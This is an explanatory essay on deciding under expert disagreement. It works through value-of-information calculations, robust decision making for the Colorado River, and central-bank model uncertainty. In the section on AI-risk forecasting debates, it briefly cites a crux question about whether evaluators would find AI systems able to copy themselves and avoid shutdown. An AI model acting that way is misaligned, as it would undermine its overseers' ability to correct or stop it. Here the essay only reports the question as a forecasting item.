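A maximin regulator chooses strict restriction, which limits its largest expected loss to 100. Learning which group is right wouldn't improve its worst case, because it would still lose 100 if the concerned group were right. It therefore places no value on the answer and would refuse to pay even a small amount for a good chance of saving 99.

Under minimax regret, learning which group is right reduces the largest regret from 40 to 0, because the regulator can then choose the best option. The regulator would pay up to 40 for the answer, more than if it were minimising expected loss. Under the smooth ambiguity model with equal weights, it would pay at most about 36 at g = 2 and about 7 at g = 10. Moderate ambiguity aversion makes the answer more valuable because the regulator is almost indifferent between safeguards and restriction at g = 2. Strong aversion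 reduces its value towards zero, as under maximin.

Learning which group is right can't have negative value under any of these rules, but evidence can have negative value if the groups interpret it in opposite ways. In the earlier example of dilation, the safety test widened the range of probabilities whatever its result, so a maximin regulator would choose not to run it even if it were free.

### Choosing which uncertainty to study

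Runge and colleagues used these formulas to help the manager of a wildlife refuge in Wisconsin. Conservationists had been reintroducing whooping cranes, an endangered species, to eastern North America since 2001. By spring 2009, the new population had produced 41 nests with eggs but only one chick that survived to fledge.

At a workshop, experts listed 34 possible explanations, kept the eight they found most credible, and gave each a weight. Ten experts predicted how well seven strategies would work under each explanation. The analysts combined the number of breeding pairs, breeding success, survival and body condition into a score from 0 to 1. Restoring meadows to provide more food had the highest expected score, 0.590. If the manager could learn the true explanation first, the expected score would rise to 0.707, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was 0.117, an improvement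 of 19.9%. The table shows three of the explanations.

| Explanation | Weight | Best strategy if true | Its score | Score for restoring meadows | Share of EVPI |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black flies drive the birds off their nests | 29.1% | Stop removing eggs | 0.589 | 0.373 | 54% |
| The refuge has too little food | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0.992 | 0.992 | Under 1% |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.740 | 0.363 | 32% |

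The food shortage had the second-highest weight, but testing it was worth almost nothing because the manager would restore the meadows anyway. The number of breeding pairs wasn't worth investigating either. The experts' predictions for it varied across the eight explanations, but restoring meadows was best under all of them.

More than half of the calculated value depends on an odd prediction. If black flies were the cause, the experts expected the refuge to do better if it stopped taking apparently abandoned eggs for captive rearing than if it killed the flies. Runge and colleagues suspected that the experts might have been tired or misunderstood the question, or that averaging had created a false pattern. If killing the flies, which scored 0.425, had been the best response, confirming the black-fly explanation would have contributed about 0.015 to the EVPI instead of 0.063.

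The analysts also averaged the experts' predictions, so the EVPI measures the value of learning which explanation is right rather than which expert is right. They believed the differences between explanations mattered more but didn't test this.

A manager can also learn by acting. Restoring meadows was the best strategy given what the experts knew, but it would reveal little about why the nests failed. Unless the refuge could measure the results very precisely, ending egg removal would reveal the most, followed closely by swapping eggs. A manager who expects to revise the policy every year may therefore do better to start with a strategy that looks worse.

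### The cost of waiting

Waiting is worthwhile only if the value of the information exceeds the loss in the meantime. Suppose a free study would establish for certain which group is right, but would take five years, and the losses in the original table build up evenly over 20 years. The regulator chooses a policy for the first five years, then switches to the best one still available. The next table shows its expected loss with equal weights. Without the study, its lowest possible expected loss would be 80.24.

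| Policy during the study | All policies reversible | Restriction impossible once the technology is in use | Restriction impossible to lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave alone | 69.3 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| Require safeguards | **57.9** | 72.9 | **57.9** |
| Restrict strictly | 62.9 | **62.9** | 100 |

If every policy is reversible, the regulator should require safeguards while it waits. The delay reduces the value of the answer by a quarter, from 29.74 to about 22.3, so the regulator should pay no more than about 22.3 for the study.

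If the technology can't be withdrawn once people are using it, the regulator should restrict it during the study, even though safeguards would be better if there were no study. Economists call the benefit of keeping a later choice open *option value*. Option value doesn't always favour caution. If restriction would permanently drive an industry abroad, for example, safeguards keep the choice open. A regulator that wants to wait for more evidence therefore has to decide which of its policies it could reverse.

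In a fast epidemic, even a short delay can remove most of the value of resolving a disagreement. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) studied foot-and-mouth disease, which led Britain to cull about 7 million animals in 2001. It compared four culling policies using three versions of one model, each with a different assumption about how far the disease spreads between farms. The versions did not come from rival teams. The table shows the cost of lost livestock, in millions of pounds, for the two best policies.

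| Spread between farms | Cull infected farms and their dangerous contacts | Also cull neighbouring farms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mostly short distances | **55.1** | 81.7 |
| As in 2001 | 1,901.3 | **1,162.2** |
| Longer distances | **221.1** | about 378 |

The paper prints 221.1 for the last entry too, but its averages imply about 378.

With equal weights on the three assumptions, the wider cull is best and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is £61.2 million. With half the weight on the 2001 pattern, the EVPI is £45.9 million. If officials learned the true pattern one month into the outbreak, they would recover about a third of that value in the first case and less than 2% in the second. With equal weights, the prospect of learning also makes it better to start with the smaller cull and extend it if necessary, because culling can't be reversed.

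The value of resolving a disagreement also depends on whether anyone can act on the answer. Shea and colleagues modeled a measles outbreak in which it was uncertain which age groups lacked immunity. Resolving that uncertainty reduced cases most, by about 10,000 or 12%, when clinics could give around 35,000 vaccine doses a day. Clinics that could give far fewer would take too long to vaccinate older children, even if those children needed it, while clinics that could give far more could vaccinate a wide range of ages anyway.

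### Rival models of an epidemic

*Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 37 published Ebola models. It compared reducing transmission in the community, improving hospital care and making funerals safer, and varied how much each measure would achieve for its cost. The table gives the number of cases in a simulated population of 10,000, with every model weighted equally.

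| Budget | Expected cases under the best single measure | Fewer cases if everything is known | Fewer cases if only the right model is known | Fewer cases if only cost-effectiveness is known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1,829 | 343 | 185 | 206 |
| Medium | 881 | 366 | 296 | 115 |
| High | 621 | 356 | 326 | 30 |

In Li and colleagues' analysis, complete knowledge would prevent about the same number of additional cases whether the budget is low or high. They conclude that information is worth more when budgets are larger, because it would reduce cases by 18.7% with a low budget and 57.3% with a high one. The percentage rises mainly because a larger budget already prevents most cases, leaving fewer remaining. The budget does affect which research is most useful. With a low budget, finding out what each measure achieves for its cost is about as useful as finding out which model is right,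 whereas with a high budget almost all the value comes from identifying the right model.

Teams can also disagree widely about an epidemic without disagreeing about what to do. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams with 17 models to project COVID-19 in an American county of 100,000 people from May to November 2020. The teams compared four policies for non-essential workplaces:

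- stay closed for six months
- reopen when new cases fell to 5% of their peak
- reopen two weeks after the peak
- reopen immediately

The models' estimates of total infections after an immediate reopening varied widely, but every model ranked that policy worst for infections. The rankings for deaths and hospital admissions were also generally consistent, with staying closed best. The researchers found no obvious uncertainty that would reverse the choice. They didn't calculate the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), but learning which model was right would probably have been worth little to an official who cared only about health.

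An official who also cared about the cost of closures might have needed to resolve the disagreement. In the combined projection, staying closed meant 184 days of closure and about 8,500 infections. Reopening two weeks after the peak meant 96 days of closure and 46% fewer infections than the roughly 48,000 expected from reopening immediately. Whether the extra 88 days were worthwhile depended on how many infections they would prevent, and the models gave different estimates of that number.

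Some of the disagreement was easy to resolve. In the first round, the teams counted days of closure from different dates, so their figures varied. After one discussion, their figures for the two extreme policies matched. Officials can clear up misunderstandings like this before calculating whether further research is worth the money.

### Looking for evidence on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate between the sceptics and the concerned also tested whether near-term evidence could settle their disagreement about AI. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The groups' median forecasts moved only slightly closer, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding is unlikely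 to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned participants would be reassured if it didn't. But for the median pair of participants, the answer to one of the top questions would be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, about 5%.

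A change of that size would not alter the regulator's decision in the example. If the concerned group came down from 25% to 23.8%, it would still want restriction, the sceptics would still want to leave the technology alone, and equal weighting would still favour safeguards. However, a small average change can include a rare large one. Suppose there were a 2% chance of a result that would raise the regulator's own probability from 12.55% to 30%. With that result, the regulator would switch from safeguards to restriction and reduce its expected loss by 64, so resolving the question would be worth about 1.3 in advance (2% of 64).

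Part of the disagreement is about timing, which evidence available by 2030 might not settle. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The groups would therefore disagree much less about a policy meant to last for centuries than about one designed for this century.

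The regulator doesn't yet have a reason to favour either side based on accuracy on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

Better questions might help resolve a disagreement. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts of extinction.

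On average, the questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The difference was statistically significant despite the small number of raters, but the platform questions were a weak benchmark because nobody had chosen them for this purpose. The most informative 2030 question asked whether AI systems would seriously disrupt people's lives, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the most informative platform question.

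The "value of information" measure used by McCaslin and colleagues captures how much a forecaster's beliefs are expected to change, not how much a decision would improve. An event that raised a sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1% would score well, yet the sceptic would still want the regulator to leave the technology alone. A regulator choosing which questions to fund would have to ask which answers would move a forecast past 3.8% or 16.7%, the points at which the best option changes.

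The regulator would also have to ask what the forecasters assumed about policy in the new forecast. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with such a disruption as without one. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, because a frightening incident could also push governments to act and so reduce the risk. Forecasters who expect that response might barely raise their estimates after an incident, but that would not be a reason for the regulator to hold back.

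## Robust decision making in long-term planning

Often no affordable research will settle a disagreement before a decision is due. Water and flood planners regularly have this problem because climate models give different projections of the conditions they must build for. Many use *robust decision making* (RDM), in which they test strategies against many simulated futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. The American research organisation RAND developed RDM around 2000, and some people now propose using it for frontier AI.

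### The procedure

In ordinary decision analysis, the parties first agree on probabilities and then rank the options by one number, such as expected loss. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written partly by RAND researchers, repeats a common criticism of this "predict-then-act" approach: it rewards advisers for appearing more confident than their evidence justifies. RDM postpones the question of probabilities. It has four steps:

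1. The parties list the strategies, the uncertainties, the models that link actions to outcomes, and the measures of success they care about.
2. Analysts simulate each strategy in many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. An algorithm searches the results for the conditions under which a strategy fails. Analysts call this *scenario discovery*.
4. The parties revise the strategy to cope with those conditions, and the analysts test it again.

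*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. They used 1,611 futures to represent a much larger set of possibilities, then concentrated on the five uncertainties that mattered most. They introduced probabilities only after that, by mapping which policy was better for each pair of probabilities assigned to severe climate damage and to departures from classical economic assumptions. The combination was preferable if both were at least moderately likely. Two people with different probabilities could use such a map to check whether their disagreement affected the choice.

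### Finding where a strategy fails

Suppose the regulator is also unsure how well safeguards would work, so that the loss from a catastrophe with safeguards in place could be 200, 350, 500, 650 or 800. Combining these values with catastrophe probabilities of 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% gives 30 futures. If the regulator counts an expected loss above 90 as a failure, safeguards fail in 11 of the 30.

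Scenario discovery is a search for a simple description of those failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fit the description. *Density* is the share of the futures fitting the description that are failures.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability at least 15%, loss at least 500 | 9 | 9 | 82% | 100% |
| Probability at least 15%, loss at least 350 | 12 | 10 | 91% | 83% |
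| Probability at least 10%, loss at least 350 | 16 | 11 | 100% | 69% |

Widening the description catches more failures but also includes more futures in which safeguards would have been good enough.

The regulator can't soon measure the probability of a catastrophe, but it may be able to test the safeguards. It could plan to add an emergency shutdown system if tests suggest that a catastrophe would still cause a loss of 500 or more. If the system limits that loss to 250 and raises the loss without a catastrophe from 20 to 30, the revised plan fails in only one of the 30 futures. Planners call this an *adaptive plan*. The test result is a *signpost*, which the planner monitors, and 500 is the *trigger*, the value at which the plan changes.

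### Forecasts for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and to Mexico. Legal entitlements to its water exceed its average natural flow, which was about 16.4 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 2011. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) Projections of future flow vary with the method used.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), carried out with the seven basin states, looked ahead to 2060. RAND joined in January 2012 to help identify the system's weak points using RDM. Some supply scenarios resampled recorded flows, while others drew on reconstructions of earlier flows or on climate models. The analysts combined the supply scenarios with several demand scenarios and two assumptions about how the government would run the main reservoirs, Lake Powell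 and Lake Mead, after 2026. This produced more than 20,000 simulated futures.

The analysts defined failure separately for water supply, electricity, recreation, flood control and wildlife. They also looked for signposts that came before failures. The table gives the signposts for four of the water supply failures, with flows in millions of acre-feet.

| Failure | Reservoir level at the signpost | Five-year average flow at the signpost | Warning |
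|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet | Mead at 1,040 feet | 13.35 | 3 years |
| Lower Basin is short by more than 1 over two years | Mead at 1,060 feet | 13.51 | 3 years |
| Lower Basin is short by more than 1.5 over five years | Mead at 1,075 feet | 13.51 | 3 years |
| Less than 75 flows from the Upper to the Lower Basin over ten years | Powell at 3,490 feet | 12.39 | 5 years |

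The study team assembled four portfolios from more than 150 suggestions for saving or adding water. Adopting everything in the largest portfolio as early as possible reduced the share of years with failures from over 50% to as little as 5% on some measures. Waiting for signposts before adopting each option lowered the annual cost in 2060 by more than 25%. Some futures still left the reservoirs very low. Differences in water supply usually mattered more than differences in demand or reservoir policy.

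The cost saving depends on early preparation. The signposts give three to five years' warning, but large water projects typically take decades, as Becker points out in *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years*. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged that its signposts did not indicate when to begin feasibility studies, permits or construction. Somebody would have to do much of that work early, for projects that might never be needed.

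All four portfolios included urban water conservation, farm conservation with water transfers, and air cooling for power plants. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists urban and farm conservation and groundwater desalination among the options that consistently helped. States could support such measures without agreeing on future river flows. But the study was not meant to produce a decision, and the states still had to settle what to adopt.

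### The deadlock over the 2026 guidelines

The harder decision was how to share shortages after the existing reservoir guidelines expired in 2026. According to an article reposted on the blog Coyote Gulch (2025), the government stopped relying on best-guess forecasts in these negotiations and instead tested operating strategies for robustness. Carly Jerla, who leads the Bureau of Reclamation's long-term planning, said the earlier policies "weren't robust enough".

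The states still did not agree. According to its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the Bureau of Reclamation evaluated six alternatives without reaching consensus on long-term operations. On 21 August 2026 the government adopted a ten-year "Decision Framework", which sets operating guidelines only for 2027 and 2028. Becker reports that the framework allows cuts of up to 40% in the shared supply of Arizona, California and Nevada, and that the government will issue a new plan every two years if the deadlock continues. California's supply was expected to fall by about 10% through 2028.

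Water users can prepare for an adaptive plan only if they know in advance which conditions will lead to which cuts. Revising the plan every two years is flexible, but after 2028 users know only the range of possible cuts. A manager at Southern California's main water wholesaler told Becker that the arrangement does not let the wholesaler plan for the future.

The old Colorado River agreements expired on 1 October. By then Nevada was suing the federal government, and the states' commissioners had not negotiated for months, though they had exchanged drafts (FOX 13 News, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?*, 2026). Upper Basin officials argue that poor snowfall already limits their supply, so they have nothing left to cut. This dispute is largely about who should bear the loss, and handling rival flow forecasts better can't resolve it. *Decision-Making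 under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) recommends modelling disputes about values separately from disputes about facts, so that negotiators can tell whether a deadlock calls for more evidence or a debate about priorities.

*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* lists the Colorado work among the method's successes. That description fits the 2012 study, in which rival states accepted a common set of futures and found measures that helped in many of them, but it doesn't fit the later guidelines. The same paper cites flood planners in New Zealand, who used a related method of adaptive planning to produce a long-term plan. Their case is better evidence that people can settle on a plan without first agreeing on a forecast.

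None of these cases can show that a robust plan did better than the alternative would have. Both reservoirs reached record lows in August 2026, but KSL's *Record-low Lake Powell gets help from water release at Flaming Gorge* reports that this followed a winter with the lowest snowpack yet observed, so the lows are weak evidence against the planning. Mogensen and Thorstad write that studies evaluating RDM have looked at how people use and perceive it, because its long-term results are not yet available.

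### Why measures of robustness disagree

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared robust strategies with optimal and precautionary ones in a simple model. In the model, a town wants to release pollution into a lake, but too much could push the lake past an unknown threshold and damage it irreversibly. Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of robustness: giving up some expected performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

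The definitions don't always agree so well. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail et al., 2018) explains that measures can rank options differently because they use either absolute performance or regret, focus on different futures, and combine the results in different ways. The regulator's 30 futures illustrate this, with the best option on each measure in bold.

| Measure | Leave alone | Require safeguards | Restrict strictly |
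|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average expected loss | 125.2 | **80.1** | 100 |
| Largest expected loss | 250 | 215 | **100** |
| Futures with an expected loss of 90 or less | 10 | **19** | 0 |
| Futures with an expected loss of 100 or less | 15 | 21 | **30** |
| Futures with a regret of 15 or less | 10 | **18** | 12 |
| Futures in which the option is best | 7 | **14** | 9 |

Raising the acceptable loss from 90 to 100 changes strict restriction from the least robust option to the most robust. A regulator that reports only that its policy is "robust" therefore omits the acceptable loss it assumed, which may have determined that result.

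### Whether robustness hides probabilities

RDM rests on the intuition that a policy can be optimal under someone's best guess but disastrous under other distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad think this intuition also counts against E-admissibility, maximin and the Hurwicz rule, which can all base a choice on one or two distributions even if a different option does better under most of the others.

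Anyone who claims that a strategy does well in most futures has given each future a weight, and those weights behave like probabilities. If they are probabilities, we are back to ordinary expected value, as Grünwald and Halpern noted about weighted credal sets. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who wrote an early account of robustness in 1972, accepted a similar equivalence. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta's measure gives the same ranking as expected utility if all outcomes are equally likely and each has a utility of 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

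The regulator can change its answer just by choosing different futures. Suppose it replaces the six evenly spaced probabilities with 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 25%, each roughly three times the one before. The range is the same and there are still 30 futures. But leaving the technology alone now has a regret of 15 or less in 21 futures, compared with 15 futures for safeguards, so the most robust option on that measure changes. Similarly, the Colorado study's charts of typical reservoir levels pool all the supply scenarios, so each scenario's influence depends on how many simulations it contributes.

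Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply for RDM. Weights on a set of distributions are probabilities only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct, and a defender of RDM might deny that the evidence supports any single one. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because supporters of RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of distributions, as they usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

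A stronger defense of RDM is that it isn't meant to choose a strategy. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. Scenario discovery fits this description well. Within the regulator's model, safeguards fail whenever the probability is at least 15% and the loss at least 500, however many such futures the analysts include. Only the coverage, the density and the number of failures depend on the sample. RDM is therefore more reliable for identifying the conditions for failure than for ranking strategies by how often they succeed. The regulator still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter, which requires at least a rough probability.

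### Good enough or best

RDM analysts usually count the futures in which a strategy is good enough, an approach called *satisficing*, rather than those in which it is best. Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, which inspired RDM, instead selects the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability distributions.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by treating each distribution as a voter. Starr's criterion is then like an election in which everyone votes for one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. If the regulator's 30 futures are the voters, safeguards get 14 votes, strict restriction nine and leaving alone seven. If the regulator replaced safeguards with two almost identical versions, each best in seven futures, strict restriction would win. Satisficing is like *approval voting*, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Both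 versions would still meet the threshold of 90 in about 19 futures, more than any other option.

This defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RDM analysts usually define it by regret, which depends on the other options available. Adding a losing option can therefore still change the winner, as the subsidy did under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute threshold for this reason. They add that avoiding catastrophe is an absolute goal, because a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it, although every policy's regret might then be zero.

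An absolute threshold has its own drawback, since raising it from 90 to 100 changed the choice from safeguards to restriction. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may not be the best alternative to Starr's criterion. Other voting methods use each voter's full ranking of the candidates and need no threshold, which they consider the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing.

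## Central banks and rival models of the economy

Most committees that set interest rates meet about eight times a year. Their advisers use models that give different estimates of how interest rates affect spending, jobs and prices. A committee can't wait for economists to agree, because leaving the rate unchanged is also a decision.

### Brainard's principle

In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked how far a policymaker should move when the effect of moving is uncertain. Suppose inflation is one point away from its target, and each unit of policy closes the gap by an amount with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the bank moves by i, the average squared gap that remains is

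(1 − i)² + 0.25i².

The first term is the gap the bank expects to leave, and the second is the uncertainty its own move creates. A full correction, i = 1, gives 0.25. The best move is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which gives 0.20. In general, the best move is the gap multiplied by mean/(mean² + variance).

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) derives the same formula for a simple inflation-targeting model and explains when it doesn't apply. A central bank has reason to hold back only when it is uncertain about the effect of its own instrument. Shocks that merely add to inflation, such as a jump in oil prices, add the same variance whatever the bank does.

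Central bankers have found the principle appealing. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that Alan Blinder, a former Federal Reserve vice-chairman, said policymakers should work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". He called this extremely wise but admitted that the result isn't robust. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, comparing the principle to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown. Reinhart's *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World* (2003) notes that a substantial body of later research found exceptions to the principle.

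Brainard himself pointed out that the bank may need to do more than it would under certainty if policy tends to work best when the gap is largest. Suppose the size of the gap is also uncertain, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with the effect of policy is 0.75. The best move is then 1.1.

### Two economists and one interest rate

Brainard's numbers also fit a dispute between two economists whom the bank weights equally. One is sure that each unit of policy closes the gap by 0.5, and the other is sure that the figure is 1.5.

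| Move | Squared gap if the effect is 0.5 | Squared gap if the effect is 1.5 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.67 (best if the effect is 1.5) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | **0.20** |
| 1 | **0.25** | **0.25** | 0.25 |
| 2 (best if the effect is 0.5) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A bank that minimises its average loss moves by 0.8. Maximin requires the full correction of 1, because in the worst case policy is weak and a move of 0.8 leaves most of the gap. Minimax regret also gives 1 here, since each economist's model includes a move that would close the gap completely. The smooth ambiguity model gives a move between 0.8 and 1. Caution about which economist is right therefore leads to a larger move than Brainard's caution about variance.

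The table also shows why following only the more credible economist is risky. If the first economist had 51% of the weight, a bank that followed only that economist would move by 2 and expect a loss of almost 2, about ten times the expected loss from averaging.

### Robust control

When two economists disagree, the bank at least has a list of possibilities. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed methods for a bank that has one model, the *reference model*, and suspects that the model is wrong in ways nobody can list. Their *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) describes *robust control* as a way to find decisions that work well for a set of models surrounding the reference model.

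The calculation resembles a game. The bank chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent then replaces the reference model's probabilities, p, with less favourable ones, q. The opponent pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. Under *multiplier preferences*, the bank picks the action a that minimises

max over q of { E_q[L(a)] − θ × D(q, p) }

where E_q[L(a)] is the expected loss under q and θ is the price of departing from the reference model. D is *relative entropy*, the sum over all outcomes of q × ln(q/p). It is zero when q and p are the same. A very high θ leaves the bank minimising ordinary expected loss, while a low θ lets the opponent choose much worse models. In a related version, called *constraint preferences*, the opponent pays nothing but can't go beyond a fixed relative entropy.

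The maximum equals θ × ln E_p[exp(L(a)/θ)]. To apply this formula to the technology regulator's table, let the reference probability of catastrophe be 12.55%, the average of the two groups' forecasts, and let θ be 500. Against safeguards, the opponent raises that probability to about 27%, which raises the expected loss from 80 to 151. Subtracting the penalty of 39 gives safeguards a score of 112. Strict restriction loses 100 whether or not a catastrophe happens, so the opponent can't make it worse. Since 100 is the lower loss, the regulator restricts the technology. With θ above about 750, it would keep the safeguards.

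Unlike the smooth ambiguity model, this method doesn't need the experts' separate forecasts. It would give the same answer if both groups had said 12.55%, because it guards against errors in the reference model rather than disagreement. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* draws this distinction between not knowing how much weight each model in a family deserves and fearing that every model in the family is wrong.

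### How much to distrust the reference model

Hansen and Sargent limit how low θ can be set by checking whether the bank's data could distinguish the reference model from the opponent's worst-case model. The *detection-error probability* is the chance that a statistical test, given as much data as the bank has, would confuse the two. If the test would almost never confuse them, θ is too low, and the bank is guarding against a model that its own data already rule out.

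Suppose the reference model predicts that shocks to inflation average zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point a quarter, and the worst-case model shifts their average by 0.2 points. With 100 independent quarters of data, a test that picks whichever model fits better would be wrong about 16% of the time, so a bank could reasonably guard against a shift of that size. If the shift were 0.5 points, the test would be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

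The test limits the bank's distrust, but somebody still has to judge whether an error rate of 5%, 10% or 20% is the right limit, and nobody can derive that number from the data.

### Why robustness can mean acting more strongly

The result depends on what the opponent is allowed to change. In work described by the Bank of England, Sargent let the opponent change how long shocks to inflation last. The worst case was then a shock that lasted longer than expected. The robust policy could be more aggressive than the policy that ignored uncertainty, because a bank that fears persistent inflation has a reason to stop it early. In the simpler model used for Brainard's formula, the two policies are the same.

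Alexei Onatski and James Stock found that most robust rules were aggressive, though some were more cautious than the certainty rule. So a committee member who argues for going slowly because of uncertainty also needs to say whether that uncertainty is about how strongly interest rates work or about how long inflation will last.

### A rule tuned to one model

A policy's robustness to variations on one reference model can also be misleading if experts are divided between very different models. Levin and Williams (2003) compared three such models in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*. In the first, people look ahead when deciding what to spend and charge. In the second, spending and inflation depend only on the past. The third combines the two.

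They considered simple rules that set the interest rate using its previous value, inflation and the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain. They measured each rule's loss by combining the variability of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate. The table shows how much higher the loss is than under the best possible policy for each model, with inflation and the output gap weighted equally and interest-rate changes given half that weight.

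| Rule chosen for | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| The mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| The backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| The lowest average loss | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| The smallest maximum loss | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For comparison, the loss in the United States was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s.

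The first rule fails because it multiplies the previous interest rate by about 1.5, so one increase leads to further increases. If people look ahead, they expect those increases and spend less now, and inflation falls before the bank has to make all of them. If people look only at the past, expected increases don't affect their spending, and the interest rate swings ever more widely. Making the forward-looking model's rule robust to errors in that model's parameters worsens the problem, because the robust versions respond even more strongly to the previous rate.

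Averaging does much better. The resulting rule multiplies the previous rate by about 0.6 and performs tolerably in all three models. Switching to the maximin rule reduces the loss in the mixed model from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises it in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. The loss in the mixed model is high whatever the bank does, so maximin gives priority to reducing it, even though it can't be reduced much. Minimax regret would avoid this mistake, since the largest regret is about 3 for the average-loss rule and about 10 for the maximin rule.

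Levin and Williams mention the economist Patrick Minford's interpretation, in which each member of a committee believes a different model and a robust rule is one that nobody considers terrible. The members' compromise depends on shared values, however. When the loss function gave output no weight, even the rule that did best on average across the models produced losses 57% to 75% higher than those of a bank that knew the right model. The best policy then hardly responded to the output gap in the forward-looking models but responded strongly in the backward-looking one.

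They also tried the averaging rule, with the same weights as in the table, in five other models. Its loss was between 5% and 52% above the best possible. This was a useful check because a compromise among three models could easily have failed in a fourth. But all five models included some forward-looking behaviour, so the check was limited.

### Averaging before choosing

*Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments* (Brock, Durlauf and West, 2003) gives the general argument for averaging. Policymakers need to know what will happen under each policy rather than which model is true. They can therefore average each policy's expected loss across the models, as the regulator did across the two groups, but with each model weighted by its probability given the data. Choosing a policy using only the best-fitting model leaves out the chance that this model is wrong.

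Brock and colleagues also want economists to change what they report. A committee can't decide whether to adopt a policy just from a finding that its effect is statistically significant. It would be more useful to report the distribution of likely results under each option and how those results vary from model to model.

Brock, Durlauf and West (2004) later applied the approach to interest rates in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*. *Comments on Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation* counts 128 specifications, half of them backward-looking and half combining forward- and backward-looking behaviour. Brock, Durlauf and West conclude that the *Taylor rule*, which sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap, performs well across models. Rules that also use previous interest rates may do better, which is consistent with Levin and Williams's finding that a moderate response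 to the previous rate helps.

### A discredited model and the inflation of the 1970s

Averaging across models can still give an unlikely model a large influence. In *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, Cogley and Sargent (2004) use this to explain why American inflation stayed high until the early 1980s, even though by the early 1970s there was strong statistical evidence that higher inflation would not permanently reduce unemployment.

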